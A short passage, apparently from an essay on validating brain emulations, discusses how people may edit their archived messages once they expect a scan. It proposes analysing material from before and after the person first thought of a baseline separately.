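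People who know what an archive is for can also change what they put in it. Koo and colleagues cite Joseph Walther's argument that people have more control over how they present themselves in messages than face to face, because they can take their time and edit. Someone who expects researchers to read their messages has another reason to edit them. A man who has booked a scan might start writing kinder letters and giving more to charity, hoping that his emulation will have to be equally kind and generous.

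For this reason, the first step of the procedure is to record when the person first thought of having a baseline. Researchers could then analyse the material from before and after that date separately. A sudden change would be a reason to suspect pretence, but the prospect of a destructive scan might also make someone rethink their life. The earlier material is less likely to be a performance, but the later material is closer to the person who would enter the scanner, so the held-out decisions should come from both periods. Researchers should report separately how well they predicted the decisions from each period.
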